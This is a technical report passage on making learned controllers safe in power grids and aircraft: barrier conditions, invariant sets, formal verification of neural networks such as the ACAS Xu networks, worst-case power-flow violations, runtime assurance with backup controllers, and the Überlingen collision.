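Suppose the frequency deviation must stay above −0.5 Hz, it is now −0.4 Hz, and α is 2 per second. Then h = 0.1, and the frequency may fall by at most 0.2 Hz per second. If the predicted fall is 0.35 Hz per second, the controller must offset the remaining 0.15 Hz per second by supplying 150 MW on the example grid. At −0.49 Hz, the permitted fall is 0.02 Hz per second, so the controller must supply 330 MW for the same predicted fall. Even if the frequency always falls as fast as the condition allows, h shrinks as 0.1e⁻²ᵗ and never reaches zero.

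To apply this to a learned policy, a filter projects the policy's command at every instant, replacing it with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality.

### Barrier conditions on transient frequency

Zhang and Cortés combined an energy condition and a barrier condition in one hand-designed controller. They tested it on the 39-node grid, with a load of about 6 GW and controllers at three of the ten generators. The permitted band was 59.8 to 60.2 Hz, and the controllers acted only when the frequency was more than 0.1 Hz from the nominal 60 Hz. When another generator lost its power supply for 30 seconds, the controllers kept the frequency inside the band, which it had left in the test without them. The guarantee covers only nodes that have a controller, so the frequency at the other seven generators could still leave the band.

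Zhang and Cortés also calculate how measurement errors affect the guarantee. If only the power measurement is wrong, and by at most a quarter of the controller setting γ, their formula widens the guaranteed frequency band by 0.033 Hz on each side. If the error can be as large as γ, the formula gives no guaranteed band. Raising γ makes the controller more tolerant of errors in measured power but more sensitive to errors in measured frequency.

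Yuan, Zhao and Cortés added learning to this approach in 2024. According to *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026), the 2024 method gives conditions under which a distributed learned controller is stable and keeps frequency within safe limits. It also assigns safety budgets dynamically to reduce over-caution.

### Learning inside an invariant set

The limits themselves usually do not form an invariant set. Suppose a rotor's angle must stay below 0.1 radians, and the strongest available control slows it by 0.02 radians per second squared. If the angle is 0.05 radians and rising at 0.05 radians per second, the rotor will turn at least another 0.0625 radians before it stops, so it will exceed the limit even though it is within it now.

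Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, calculate a region that excludes such states. They use a linear model:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Edₜ

where x holds the angles and frequencies, u the control, and d a disturbance that can take any value within stated bounds. Their method then works as follows:

1. Before training, find a large region S, inside the limits, that a simple linear controller can keep the system in whatever the disturbance does.
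2. At each step, work out which controls keep the next state in S for every permitted disturbance. In a linear model, these controls form a polytope.
3. Let the neural network choose among them through a gauge map, the formula described earlier that turns any network output into a feasible action.

The linear controller's command supplies the interior point that the gauge map needs. If the state starts in the interior of S, every network output keeps it in S, so the policy is safe during and after training.

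The test grid had nine nodes, with three generators, three controllable inverters and three varying loads, and a control step of 0.05 seconds. The learned policy performed better on the control objective than the linear controller, with the same guarantee. Tabas and Zhang also trained a network with a penalty for exceeding the 0.1-radian limit. That network stayed within the limit by the end of training but exceeded it in a later test. The policy with the gauge map stayed within the limit from the same starting point and under the same disturbances.

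The method is conservative because its disturbance bounds have to cover errors in the linear model as well as changes in load. Wider bounds shrink S, and if they are too wide, no such region exists.

### When the actuators run out

A barrier condition assumes that the controller can deliver whatever response the condition requires. Suppose the controller in the earlier example can supply only 300 MW of the 350 MW shortfall. The frequency then falls by at least 0.05 Hz per second. The condition permits that rate only until the deviation reaches −0.475 Hz. Beyond that point no command satisfies the condition, and the frequency crosses the limit within half a second.

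The barrier condition even makes this case worse, because its gradual response delays the crossing for only about 1.2 seconds, while full output from −0.4 Hz would have delayed it for 2 seconds. Other reserves could have used the extra 0.8 seconds or so. An invariant set calculated with the 300 MW cap would have shown beforehand that the controller could not handle this loss.

Albustami and colleagues faced the same problem with a more realistic model. Many grid proofs eliminate the network equations and the voltages, but Albustami's filter keeps both, so it can enforce voltage limits of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit as well as a frequency band of ±0.5 Hz. A command to a generator passes through several control components before it affects the voltage, so the filter has to constrain derivatives of h up to the fifth. If no command satisfies every barrier condition, the filter allows a violation but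 is designed to keep it small.

On a grid with four generators, a sudden load increase pushed a voltage out of its band when the filter was off, but not when it was on. The filter helped much less after a generator trip on the same grid. Converted to hertz, the published figures show that frequency deviated by up to about 0.66 Hz without the filter and 0.62 Hz with it, both well outside the frequency band.

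In one test on the 39-node grid, load rose by 15% in one second. Albustami and colleagues report that the filter reduced the worst violation by a factor of 5.6. Their measure multiplies the distances to the two voltage limits, so it exaggerates large violations. In voltage terms, the minimum rose from about 0.84 to 0.92 per unit, which reduced the violation by a factor of about 3.5. The size of the filter's command suggests that all ten control channels had reached their limits. When load rose by 20% over two seconds, the unfiltered simulation collapsed after 2.61 seconds. The filtered one did not collapse, but its voltages again fell below the band.

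These results are useful but are not hard guarantees. Albustami and colleagues could certify the limits in advance only for mild cases, such as a 2% rise in load with small forecast errors. The filter's average computing time was under the 20 milliseconds allowed, but the slowest step took 87 milliseconds. On a 140-node grid, the preparatory calculation did not finish in a practical amount of time.

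### Copying an optimal controller in a microgrid

A microgrid is a small local grid, often with little inertia, so its frequency can change quickly. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to copy an optimiser. For each sampled disturbance, the optimiser calculates the minimum support needed from wind turbines to keep the frequency above its limit. The optimiser is given the disturbance in advance, but the network has to infer it from measurements.

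Training includes a stability condition, which requires the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix, to fall at every step of a linear model. The network's non-linear units would normally make this hard to check, but each unit's output lies between two straight lines, so a proof that covers everything between those lines also covers the network. This turns the condition into a matrix inequality that standard software can solve. Training alternates between copying the optimiser and adjusting the matrices until the results of the two steps are consistent.

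The test microgrid had 33 nodes, two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. A sudden 0.75 MW imbalance pulled the frequency down to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller, but only to the limit of about 59.5 Hz with it. A second controller at another node also worked without communication between the two.

The proof covers stability in the linear model but does not bound the depth of the first dip. In tests on that model, prediction errors took some trajectories slightly past the limit. The optimiser uses as little wind support as possible, which leaves no margin between the predicted dip and the limit. Kamal and colleagues note that brief dips usually do not trigger load shedding and that an operator could set the training limit higher, which seems wise.

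In one of their early experiments, a linear controller trained without a stability condition kept the first frequency dip within the limit, but the frequency then began to swing more and more widely. This is the opposite failure from the stable grid that settles outside its band.

### Losses, delays and unknown parameters

The energy argument assumes that lines have no losses, so all the energy leaving one rotor arrives at another. Real lines lose energy, so the energy terms no longer cancel. In *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, Cui and Zhang (2021) train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function and penalise the controller whenever it violates the Lyapunov conditions. This improved stability in their case study, but penalising violations gives a much weaker guarantee than designing a controller that cannot violate the conditions.

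The monotone theorem also assumes that the controller measures and acts instantly. Under that assumption a response of any steepness is safe, but with a delay, too steep a response can make the frequency unstable. For a single rotor without damping, with a linear response of k MW per Hz and a delay of τ seconds, the frequency is stable only if kτ/M is below π/2. On the example grid, a half-second delay limits k to about 3,100 MW per Hz. Cui and colleagues simulated the inverters' frequency measurement, which gives some reassurance about the delays they modelled.

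Methods that enforce limits rely more on known parameters than the monotone theorem does. Zhang and Cortés's method needs the damping and the power flows at each controlled node. Tabas and Zhang's method needs the whole linear model, and switching a line changes that model, so S may no longer be invariant. The monotone theorem and Zhang and Cortés's method both assume constant voltages, so neither would have addressed the overvoltage behind the Iberian blackout.

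### Aircraft cannot stop

Barrier functions are difficult to apply to aircraft separation when h is the distance between two aircraft minus the required minimum. The barrier condition limits how fast the aircraft can approach each other, but an airliner cannot stop or turn on the spot. At 450 knots and a bank angle of 25 degrees, it has a turning radius of about 6.3 nautical miles and takes around 80 seconds to turn through 90 degrees.

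Suppose two such aircraft approach head-on at the same level and both turn right. If they start d nautical miles apart and turn with radius R, their smallest separation is √(d² + 4R²) − 2R. To stay 5 nautical miles apart, they must start turning when they are at least 12.3 nautical miles apart. At 10 nautical miles they are still legally separated, but right turns can no longer keep them 5 nautical miles apart. A safe region for aircraft must therefore depend on speed and heading as well as distance, and leave enough room for the aircraft to complete a manoeuvre.

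The small-drone filter described earlier used a barrier function but did not reduce close approaches, apparently because it looked only one second ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) identify a similar weakness in walking robots, where a condition on the next step can miss a fall that takes several steps to develop. They train a network to predict whether the robot will stay upright over a longer period, and use that prediction as the barrier. This reduced falls in simulation, but a barrier learned from examples can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

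More traffic makes the problem harder because each pair of aircraft adds its own condition. A right turn may satisfy one pair's condition and violate another's, so a group of aircraft can reach a state in which every pair has a safe manoeuvre but the group has none.

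## Proving that a trained network obeys a limit

The controllers in the previous section are safe because of their mathematical form, whatever values training gives them. Formal verification instead takes an ordinary trained network and tries to prove that its output obeys a limit for every input in a stated range. Testing can't prove this, because even a network with five inputs has far more possible combinations of input values than anyone can try.

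### Bounds and case splits

Most of the networks in this section consist of rectified linear units. Such a unit, written relu(z), passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A very small network might compute

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. As x rises from 0 to 0.5, y rises with it, and then y stays at 0.5. Suppose the limit to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6.

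The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each unit and combines the ranges. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y can be at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 0.6, because it combines the first unit's value at x = 1 with the second unit's value at x = 0.5 or below, and these can't occur for the same x.

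We can prove that y is at most 0.5 by splitting the range at x = 0.5. Below 0.5 the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The second case needs the algebra as well as the split, because interval arithmetic alone would still give a bound of 1 there. Lowering that bound to 0.6 with interval arithmetic would require cutting the upper half into five pieces, each 0.1 wide.

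Bound propagation keeps the algebra by enclosing each undecided unit between straight lines. The second unit is never below α(x − 0.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Since x is never negative, the first unit simply equals x, so

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 the bound is 1 again, but with α = 1 it is 0.5, so no split is needed. The leading tools search for good slopes automatically and split into cases only where the bound remains too loose.

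Mixed-integer programming handles the cases differently. It gives each undecided unit a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between −L and U, its output a must satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U b, a ≤ z + L(1 − b)

When b = 0, a must be zero, and when b = 1, a must equal z. An optimiser can then search for the input that produces the largest violation. If the search finishes, it gives the exact worst case in megawatts or volts, which is more useful than a yes or no.

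### Why the cost grows

Each undecided unit can be on or off, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Most networks are far easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex method extends the simplex algorithm for linear problems. It lets units temporarily violate the on-or-off rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repairing it five times. On networks of 300 units, splitting about a tenth of them was often enough to resolve the rest.

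The size of the input range matters at least as much as the size of the network, because most units stay either on or off throughout a small range. The winning tool at VNN-COMP 2026, an annual contest for verification tools, proved all 18 properties set for an image network with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each property concerned changes to a single image. Proofs over a controller's whole operating range are much harder, and the largest ones described below cover networks of 270 units.

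### From a collision avoidance table to 45 networks

The best-known test case is airborne collision avoidance, the last protection when separation between aircraft has failed. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise a pilot or a drone how to avoid a nearby aircraft. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move and set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, then gave the best advice for each situation. This method solves the model on the ground and does not train on data, although some press accounts call it machine learning. The result is a large table of numbers in which the aircraft looks up advice during flight.

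ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore proposed neural networks that imitate the table. Together, 45 of these networks with 300 units each need less than 3 megabytes.

These networks are research prototypes. In 2017, Katz and colleagues described TCAS, an older system, as mandatory on all large commercial aircraft. The aviation industry has since published standards for ACAS X that specify tables, so a fault in one of the networks below is not a fault in equipment that protects airliners.

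Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until vertical separation is lost determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

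### What Reluplex proved

Earlier testing had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still miss a faulty region between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have and searched for inputs that would violate them.

Two of the properties require that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. A third property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

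Reluplex also found real discrepancies. After a "weak left" turn with a large vertical separation, one network was supposed to either continue the weak left turn or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, so its output disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

Another property, which failed on 35 of 36 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues judged this failure acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The property was therefore wrong, or at least stricter than necessary, so counting violated properties can overstate the number of dangerous faults.

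The tools have become much better since then. VNN-COMP 2026 included 186 combinations of these properties and networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. These included a property on which Reluplex had timed out. Checking a single output is now routine for networks of this size.

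### From one answer to a whole encounter

Proving a property of each answer does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. Suppose another aircraft is straight ahead, and the network alternates every second between "strong left" and "strong right". It never answers "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the two properties that Reluplex proved for that situation. But the turns cancel out, and the aircraft flies almost straight towards the other one.

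Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore followed encounters from start to finish. Their approach works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions and speeds into small cells.
2. Use a verifier to find every piece of advice the network could give somewhere in each cell.
3. Work out every cell the aircraft could reach next, given bounds on how pilots and aircraft respond.
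4. Repeat until the encounter is over, and check whether any path has led to a collision.

Networks inspired by ACAS X passed this test for both horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the bounds on how the aircraft could move, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. They could restore the guarantee by adding penalties to the network's scores in flight or by lowering the penalty for alerts, so that the system warns more readily. The guarantee therefore depends on whether pilots respond as quickly and as strongly as the bounds assume.

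Another way is to require that every piece of advice be "safeable". *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) calls advice safeable if later advice can still make the encounter safe. An encounter that starts in the safeable region stays safe if the system gives only safeable advice whenever some exists. Checking the networks with Reluplex revealed thousands of counterexamples.

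Many of these may arise because the condition is so strict. At the edge of the safeable region, the network has to switch from one piece of advice to another at an exact point, and no trained network will hit such a point every time. Networks that imitate a table generally have this difficulty, because the table changes its advice abruptly and the network only approximates where. The study proposes a looser condition that allows a small zone for the switch.

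In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses neural networks only where a verifier has proved that they match the ACAS Xu tables, and uses the tables everywhere else. This saves less memory than replacing the tables completely, but it avoids relying on a network where the proof is missing. The hybrid still reproduces any fault in the original tables. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) provides a weaker guarantee, a bound on probability. Its networks imitate an open-source vertical logic only loosely modelled on ACAS X.

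### A proof with no time limit

Following every encounter step by step works only up to a fixed time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this restriction by reusing an existing safety proof for an abstract controller. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, such as an aircraft that receives new advice every second.

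The abstract controller lists all the actions allowed in each state instead of choosing one. The existing proof shows that any sequence of allowed actions keeps the aircraft in an invariant set forever. Teuber and colleagues then needed to prove only that the network's advice is on the list for every state in the set. Once a verifier has shown this, the safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit.

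Motion produces curved boundaries, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. For example, a car closing on another at relative speed v needs a distance of v²/2B to stop closing, where B is its braking rate. Teuber and colleagues enclosed the curves between straight pieces, then checked each apparent counterexample against the exact curve. Their method also avoids checking the same inputs repeatedly. It produced about 19,000 queries for the collision avoidance conditions, while a naive translation could have produced up to 39 trillion.

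They applied the method to networks that give vertical advice, for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. There is one network for each previous piece of advice, with 270 units:

| Previous advice | Result | Computing time | Regions with unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 |
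| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 hours | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 hours | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network's advice to the pilot switched from climbing to descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more. This led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later that the correct advice would have avoided.

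The number of regions does not show how likely such encounters are, because a region can be tiny. The two "safe" results also do not cover a network that fails to raise an alert at all, because Teuber and colleagues left "clear of conflict" out of the analysis, as earlier work had done. When they let the other aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found unsafe advice even from the two networks that had passed.

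Still, verification gives much stronger evidence than simulation could, whether it shows a controller to be safe or unsafe. In a separate study of an airship steering through gusts, the same team trained a controller that performed very well on average. Verification then showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its operating range, because of unlikely wind patterns that ordinary testing had not exposed.

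Closed-loop proofs for small systems have become fairly easy. One group of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 joins a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a learned description of a safe region into a single large network. The verifier checks whether the region is an invariant set and lies within the limits. Three tools solved all 12 problems, finding violations in half of them. But these systems have only two to six state variables. The 39-node grid from the previous section has ten generators and needs about 20 variables for their angles and frequencies alone.

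### The worst megawatt

Most of this research on grids concerns networks that replace optimal power flow solvers. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to calculate how badly such a network could break a limit. They trained small networks of 150 units under the DC approximation, with 100,000 solved examples for each grid, and let every load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They then used mixed-integer programming to find the demand pattern that produced the largest violation.

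The results below are in megawatts, averaged over five networks for each grid. The "average" is over test cases, and the "largest sampled" is the worst violation among all 100,000 examples.

| Grid | Generator limits: average | Largest sampled | Calculated worst case | Line limits: average | Largest sampled | Calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
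| 57 nodes | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 nodes | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 nodes | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-node grid, the average line violation in testing was about 1 MW and the largest in 100,000 examples was 16 MW, but the calculated worst case is 511 MW. The 57-node networks were certified to cause no line overloads for any demand in the range.

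Sampling misses so much because the worst cases lie at the edges of the demand range, where several loads are at their extremes together. The 118-node grid has 99 loads. If each varies independently, the chance that a random sample puts every load in the top or bottom tenth of its range is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Real demand may never reach these extremes either, since loads in neighbouring towns tend to rise and fall together. The calculated worst case covers the whole stated range, so it may be far worse than anything the grid would experience. Limiting the range to realistic demand would give a smaller and more useful number.

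Training a network on a wider range of demand than it will face can shrink its worst cases. When Venzke and colleagues trained on loads between 60% and 100% but operated only between 68% and 92%, every worst case on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of its original size. On the 118-node grid, a generator could still exceed its limit by almost 200 MW.

The proof itself also has a weakness. To save time, Venzke and colleagues treated a unit as permanently on or off if it did not switch in any of the 100,000 examples. This fixed more than half of all units. But such a unit might still switch at the edge of the range, where the worst cases are and examples are few. The true worst case could therefore be larger than the calculated one. A verifier can avoid this by fixing a unit only after proving that it cannot switch.

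### Lowering the worst case during training

If a network's worst-case violation of a limit is too large, developers can train the network to reduce it. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, built the grid's equations into the training and obtained smaller worst-case violations than with conventional networks.

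*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) includes the verifier in the training. Bound propagation gives a formula, in terms of the network's weights, for a bound on the largest possible violation, so training can lower that bound by gradient steps, just as it lowers the average error. This penalty covers every demand in the range, whereas the penalties described earlier in the report act only on violations that occur in the training examples. The method reduced worst-case violations by a factor of 10 to 100 with little loss of accuracy, and it worked on grids of up to 793 nodes.

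It did not eliminate the violations, however, and the bound covers the predicted voltages and flows rather than the state the grid would actually reach, which the study leaves to future work.

A network that sometimes exceeds the limit it was trained with can still be proven safe within the grid model, if the largest violation is known. Suppose a developer trains a network with a line limit of 88 MW, and a verifier proves that the power flow never exceeds this limit by more than 12 MW for any demand in the range. The flow will then stay within the line's actual rating of 100 MW. Even a very small average error would not prove this, because the error for some demands could still be more than 12 MW.

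### The AC power flow problems in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP has a set of 69 AC power flow problems for measuring the progress of general verification tools. The first part of each network predicts the dispatch, and the second calculates how much that dispatch violates the AC equations or the limits on lines, generators and voltages. The second part contains sines, cosines and products, which are harder to bound than rectified linear units.

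| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 52 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that calculates bounds but never splits into cases. It completed 17 proofs, while the winner completed 62. The difference gives a rough idea of how much case-splitting and careful tuning contribute.

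Each of the 62 proofs shows that the violation stays below a chosen tolerance when demand changes slightly around one selected pattern. This is a technical success, but it does not establish that 62 networks respect the grid's limits. The benchmark's designers set the tolerance and the size of the change so that a simple search would not easily find a violation. Venzke and colleagues covered the whole demand range at once, which is closer to what an operator needs, but only for the DC approximation. Nobody has yet proved a worst-case violation of zero across the whole demand range of a large grid without that approximation.

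### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Mathematical proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. An error of that size hardly matters for a power line carrying 1,000 MW, and proving a slightly stricter limit would cover it. It can matter more in collision avoidance, where the system picks the turn with the lowest score. If "strong left" and "strong right" have almost equal scores, a rounding error can reverse the turn.

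Rounding affects the verifier as well. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are right.

The organisers of VNN-COMP had to change their rules for the same reason. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample if it broke the limit to within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a limit while another received credit for breaking it. In 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers recalculated its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output counted as breaking the limit only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the result did not count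 against tools that had proved the limit held. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the limit can still depend on the software used.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the contest, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. Teuber and colleagues had built their method on nnenum, but the contest result does not show that their proofs are wrong. Even α,β-CROWN made one error, on problems designed to hide counterexamples from the tools.

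Vibecheck, which finished second overall, had no recorded errors in the main contest. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An AI-written verifier that performs this well makes verification less work, but fewer people may understand the program they are relying on. The best safeguard is for a verifier to write out its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. The organisers hope to require this in future contests.

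### Limits that the specification leaves out

A verifier checks only the property it is given. The properties that Reluplex proved concern one other aircraft, and turning away from that aircraft may lead towards a third one. Like most proofs, the Reluplex proofs also assume that the measured positions are correct.

On a grid, the most obvious omission is N-1 security. Venzke and colleagues checked networks built for a fixed set of lines, and the worst cases they found apply only while every line is in service. Extending the calculation to line outages looks feasible. Finding bounds for a network's units took an average of 3.4 minutes, and searching for the worst violations took 1.4 minutes. The bounds do not depend on the lines, so only the search would have to be repeated for each outage. Checking the 118-node grid after the loss of each of its 186 lines would therefore take between four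 and five hours. That is fast enough for a check before a network goes into service, but too slow to repeat when an unplanned combination of outages occurs.

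## Independent backups and the risk that they conflict

A proof about a neural network covers only the conditions its developers specified. Runtime assurance adds protection outside those conditions by keeping a second, simpler controller ready to take over. Power grids and aircraft already have automatic backups, and two disasters show how one safety layer can undo the protection that another provides.

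### An untrusted controller and a trusted one

In a runtime assurance system, an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally operates the system. The backup is a trusted controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor tracks the system, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands take effect.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

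The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which control researchers named in 1998. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its switching rule, which in simplified notation is:

u = u_AI, if the state one step after u_AI lies in S

u = u_backup, otherwise

Here S is an invariant set under the trusted controller and lies within every limit. If the system starts in S and the model is accurate, the system stays in S whatever the AI commands.

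Engineers can calculate S in advance, but for complex systems this is often impractical or gives a region much smaller than the true one. The monitor can instead simulate the backup during operation, starting from the state that the AI's command would produce and running the trusted controller forward for a fixed time. The simulation must stay within every limit and end in a small region already known to be safe. For an aeroplane, which cannot stop, that region might be a holding circle in empty airspace. Longer simulations allow the AI more freedom, but their predictions are less accurate.

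The safety argument does not depend on how the AI works, so developers can replace the neural network without repeating the argument. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the untrusted controller.

### When the backup must take over

Suppose two airliners approach head-on at 450 knots each. The gap closes at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If the backup needs 60 seconds to take effect, including the radio call, the pilots' response and the turn, the aircraft come up to 15 nautical miles closer in that time. To preserve 5 nautical miles, the monitor must trigger the backup while they are at least 20 apart:

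trigger distance = separation minimum + closing speed × time to take effect

If the monitor waited until the aircraft were 10 nautical miles apart, they would lose separation 20 seconds later, before the backup could help. The monitor must also allow for old data. If positions are 10 seconds old, the aircraft are 2.5 nautical miles closer than they appear, so the monitor must act when they appear to be 22.5 nautical miles apart.

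A slow backup therefore restricts even a capable AI. If the AI could safely resolve this conflict at 15 nautical miles, the monitor would still override it at 20. Cutting the backup's response time to 40 seconds would reduce the trigger distance to 15 nautical miles.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this restriction for mobile robots. Their system has several trusted controllers, works out during operation where each is safe under current conditions, and switches between them. It kept the robots safe when the team injected faults and when a neural network trained by imitation controlled them. However, a robot can usually stop, so this is weaker evidence for aircraft.

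### The aviation standard

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is an industry standard for runtime assurance on aircraft. Its second edition (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before installation that a component meets its requirements. Aviation's usual design-time evidence is hard to produce for a neural network.

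In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the draft of this edition, which they helped write. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level that the AI's job would require. So if an error by the AI could be catastrophic, engineers must build the backup to the most demanding level, even though it may fly the aircraft less efficiently than the AI.

The draft also requires that every condition in which the AI may operate be covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or bar the AI from operating under that condition. For example, if the only backup needs satellite positioning, the AI may not fly where the signal could disappear.

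One of the draft's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a conventional recovery function as the first backup and the human pilot as the second. Another is a German study of cargo drones, in which the flight ends automatically if a drone leaves a permitted area, before it reaches people.

The standard sets out an architecture but leaves the difficult calculations, such as where to set the trigger threshold, to the designer. It is also written for aircraft, so developers of control-room AI would have to make their own case that its requirements apply to their systems.

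### Protecting a device or protecting the network

Grids and aircraft had automatic backups long before anyone proposed controlling them with AI. Relays on a grid measure current or voltage and open a circuit breaker when a reading stays too high for too long. Most airliners carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend.

| Backup | What triggers it | What it protects | Possible side effect |
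|---|---|---|---|
| Overcurrent relay | High current in a line | The line | Moves power onto other lines |
| Overvoltage relay | High voltage at a power plant | The plant | Removes generation and may raise the voltage elsewhere |
| Automatic load shedding | Low frequency | The network | Cuts off customers and may raise the voltage |
| Airborne collision avoidance | A nearby aircraft on a dangerous course | The aircraft involved | May contradict the controller's plan |

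Protecting a device can harm the network. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, when one line fails, the other carries 120 MW, 20 MW above its rating. Its relay eventually disconnects it, which prevents damage to the line but leaves the customers at the far end without power.

Load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. If a grid loses 1,000 MW of generation and has no reserves, disconnecting 1,000 MW of demand restores the balance between supply and demand.

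An AI controller has to account for these backups because they act regardless of its plan. A plan that relies on a line carrying 120 MW for half an hour fails if the relay disconnects the line after ten minutes.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The collision did not involve AI. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report on the accident in 2004.

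Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction, so both aircraft descended.

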